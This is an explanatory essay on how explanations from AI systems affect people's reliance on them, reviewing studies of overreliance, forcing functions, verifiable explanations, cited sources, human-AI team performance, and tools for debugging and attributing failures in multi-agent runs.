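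| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 20) | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 78 |

Her accuracy rises by four points, but she catches four fewer of the system's mistakes. She would have done even better, making 80 correct decisions, if she had accepted every prediction without reading it.

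*Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting wrong advice. The explanations increased the officer's overreliance from 50% to 70%, but someone who saw only her accuracy would think that they had helped her. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on *p*, the share of cases the system gets right:

change in accuracy = *p* × (rise in acceptance of right advice) − (1 − *p*) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

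The explanations therefore raised her accuracy by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If the system had been right in only 60 cases, the same explanations would have lowered her accuracy by 2 points.

### More acceptance, right or wrong

Many studies had found that people made better decisions when a system explained its advice. But the systems in these studies were usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with the system more often would have improved their decisions. So in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used systems that were about as accurate as people.

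They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions. Some people saw the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. People earned a bonus for high scores, and on the reviews they could not get it just by following the system.

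On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they also saw the system's answer and confidence, they reached 89%, better than either people or the system alone. With the usual kind of explanation added, they scored 88%. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the system's answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved people's accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people could avoid these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the system less.

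The researchers also tried arguing for the second most likely answer whenever the system was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. On a law question with four options, someone who rejects the system's answer still has to find the right one.

Trials from 2026 give similar results for explanations written in ordinary language. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper describes these results as an improvement in appropriate reliance, but warns that they are not evidence that people could tell right advice from wrong.

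*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive and narrative explanations made people rely more on the system without meaningfully changing their accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a difficult question alone, then saw the system's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect of the explanations.

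### Making people think first

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the system and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) combined the two in *To Trust or to Think*.

Researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated system listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. Its explanation gave the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. The system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, and whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

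Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that interrupts quick judgements. They had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. These are the results for picking the ingredient to remove:

| | No system | Immediate advice | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
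| Correct, wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions more than tripled correct answers when the advice was wrong, but people who answered the same questions without any system still did much better.

Overall accuracy barely changed, so the forcing functions must have made people less accurate when the advice was right. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, which implies that when it was right, people answered roughly 67% of questions correctly with a forcing function, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately. That could be worthwhile for a lender if accepting a wrong prediction costs far more than rejecting a correct one.

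People tended to dislike and distrust the designs that best reduced their overreliance. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thinking. The share of them who got both choices right despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%, compared with a rise from 3% to about 6% among everyone else. The smaller rise could be chance, but both groups became better at picking the ingredient to remove.

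### When checking is easier than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they expect to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they may as well accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

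The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50, where following a line is much easier than searching for the way out, it reduced overreliance, and an exploratory analysis found that it also improved accuracy.

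The form of the explanation mattered too. A list of directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but did not reduce overreliance compared with giving no explanation, presumably because people had to trace every step themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when they earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct maze. People therefore seem to overrely at least partly because they decide that checking isn't worth the effort.

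These explanations contained a visible mistake whenever the answer was wrong, an advantage that most real explanations lack. For example, the explanation for a lending model's bad prediction can be sensible.

### The case for verifiability

Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) argue more generally that an explanation can produce *complementary performance* only to the extent that it lets the person verify the system's answer. Complementary performance means that the person and the system together do better than either does alone.

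An explanation can let people verify an answer, as when a passage from a trusted source confirms that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to verify that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. An explanation may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. A valid path proves that a maze has a solution, but if the path shown goes through a wall, the maze may still have one.

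Faithfulness matters less for a single decision than for an investigation or an appeal. An argument that the model made up afterwards can help a reader judge its answer if the reader can check the argument, while a true account of the model's weights may not help at all. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do.

An explanation can also expose an error without proving the right answer. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But the explanation for a wrong answer is often plausible, and a diagnosis can be correct even when the reason given for it is bad. A doctor who spots a bad reason therefore still has to make the diagnosis herself.

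Fok and Weld's table of 29 earlier results fits their claim. In 21 results, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the human-AI team did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the team outperformed both. In the other three, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, the team outperformed both but could also do so without explanations.

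This is weaker support than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations. They also count a study of a quiz game as a success, which is doubtful because Bansal and colleagues, including both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed that game among the cases in which the system alone did better. The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers predicted that easier checking would reduce overreliance and then tested that prediction.

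Many decisions have to be made before anyone can check the answer. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which a system makes the same prediction, that the applicant will probably repay. One applicant repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately on the first and overrelied on the second, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her reliance by whether she had reason to expect the system to do better than she would. By that standard, she may not have been at fault for missing some of the 20 wrong predictions in the opening example, and no explanation could have helped her catch those.

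### Sources and contradictions

Language models often argue for their answers, and many also provide links that a reader can check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested both. They told 308 people that a language model called Theta had answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of its answers were wrong. The explanations, which came from ChatGPT, argued that an answer was right and did not claim to describe how the model had reached it. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

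| Theta's answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as expected from Fok and Weld's argument. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% wanted to ask one after reading the answer alone, compared with 27.6% after reading an explanation as well.

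Averaged over right and wrong answers, people were most accurate with sources alone (52.6%), followed by sources and explanations together (51.5%) and explanations alone (47.7%). If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would do better with both, scoring about 74% compared with 69% for sources alone, but still much worse than the system itself. The figures for the better system are only illustrations, because people might well trust it more.

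The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. People chose whether to look, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. People can check an answer against a cited source that is reliable and settles the question, even if the model did not use that source to produce the answer.

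People could have caught some of Theta's mistakes without opening anything. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and affected only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

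Even so, people accepted most of the wrong answers whose explanations contained the evidence against them. In the meal experiment, people could similarly have checked the system's list of ingredients against the photograph. Making answers easy to check is evidently not enough. Fok and Weld note that the benefit of an explanation also depends on a person's willingness to engage with it.

### When people add something to a system

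Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with a system did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

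Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference. This result averages over many kinds of explanation, so it cannot rule out a benefit from the few that make an answer easy to verify. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that explanations may work better with some types of system than with others, but had too few studies to test this. Most of the experiments also predate today's language models.

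It mattered much more who was better at the task. When people alone did better than the system, combining them brought a gain (*g* = 0.46). When the system alone did better, adding people led to a loss compared with the system (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
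| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. If so, human review will catch fewer errors as systems become better at the task than their reviewers, unless the reviewers get something they can check without being able to do the task.

### Correcting a classifier

Rejecting a wrong answer does not repair the system, which may make the same mistake again. Someone who wants to change the system's reasoning needs to know what that reasoning is. Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and say that faithful explanations may well be useful for debugging.

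In *explanatory debugging*, the system explains its predictions to users, who correct it by changing the explanation. Kulesza and colleagues presented this method in 2015 with a program that sorted messages into two topics. It showed users which words led to each prediction and how much each counted. If a word pointed to the wrong topic, the user could reduce its importance or remove it, and the program updated its other predictions.

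The researchers compared explanatory debugging with a version in which users could only label messages. With explanatory debugging, people understood the program 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is evidence that people fixed the system's mistakes, which a survey about the tool's usefulness could not provide. But the comparison version lacked both the explanations and the controls for changing words, so the controls may have produced some or all of the gain.

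The method worked because the explanation consisted of the quantities that determined the prediction, so a user who lowered a word's importance changed the classifier itself. A language model's written reasons do not offer this control. Someone can edit the sentence "I refused because of the applicant's debts" without changing how the model will treat the next applicant's debts.

### Editing and rerunning an agent

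An agent's developer can change what the model reads before its next step. AGDebugger, a tool described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), lets developers do this for teams of agents that work by exchanging messages. It displays the messages and an overview of long runs. A developer can pause the agents or send them a new message. The developer can also return to an earlier point, edit a message and let the agents continue from there.

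The agent that investigated the database fault, for example, wrongly noted that all three servers were responding. A developer could correct that note and rerun the agent from that point several times with each version. If the agent checks the network more often with the corrected note, the error probably influenced its original decision.

The correction fixes only that run. To stop the agent from making the same mistake with another database, the developer would have to change its instructions, tools or model, then test the agent on new cases.

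The main findings of the tool's 14-participant user study are about the strategies developers used to steer agents and the importance of returning to earlier messages. These findings help explain why the tool is useful, but they are not evidence that developers fixed more faults with it than without it.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers have to find the right message before they can edit it. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a run may have hundreds of steps, and tracing a failure by hand is too expensive and prone to inconsistent results. Researchers working on *failure attribution* try to automate the search with a program that takes the record of a failed run and identifies the step responsible.

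It is surprisingly hard to say which step that is. *DCFA* (2026) looks for the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) looks for the first step after which failure was inevitable:

*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which every feasible continuation after step *t* fails

Suppose the database agent makes its false note at step 3, drops its network check at step 5, and closes the ticket with the wrong diagnosis at step 9. Correcting step 3 might have saved the run, so the first definition selects that step. But restoring the network check at step 5 might also have saved it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges that several steps can pass such a counterfactual test. Failure became inevitable only at step 9, however, because the agent could still have noticed the problem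 at step 6 or 7.

A developer would probably learn more from step 3 than from step 9, but step 5 might be the easiest to fix. The choice of step also affects tests of these programs, which compare the programs' answers with steps that people have labelled. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes a dataset of 184 failed runs, each with a single labelled step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* notes that such labels are often ambiguous and may require expert knowledge.

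*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains the two usual scores. *Step accuracy* is how often the program names the labelled step, and *agent accuracy* is how often it names a step by the right agent. High agent accuracy is much easier to achieve. If two agents take turns for 40 steps, a random guess has a 50% chance of naming the right agent but only a 2.5% chance of naming the right step.

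When Zhang and colleagues introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) has since reported better step accuracy on this benchmark than methods that ask a language model to read the record, with 79% less running time than the fastest of them. *DCFA* still describes existing methods as less accurate on long records, where developers need the most help.

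These scores measure agreement with a label, not whether developers repair more agents. A program could identify the labelled step every time and still leave the developer to work out what went wrong there and how to prevent the same error in other runs. A wrong answer could also waste the developer's time, particularly if its explanation were convincing.
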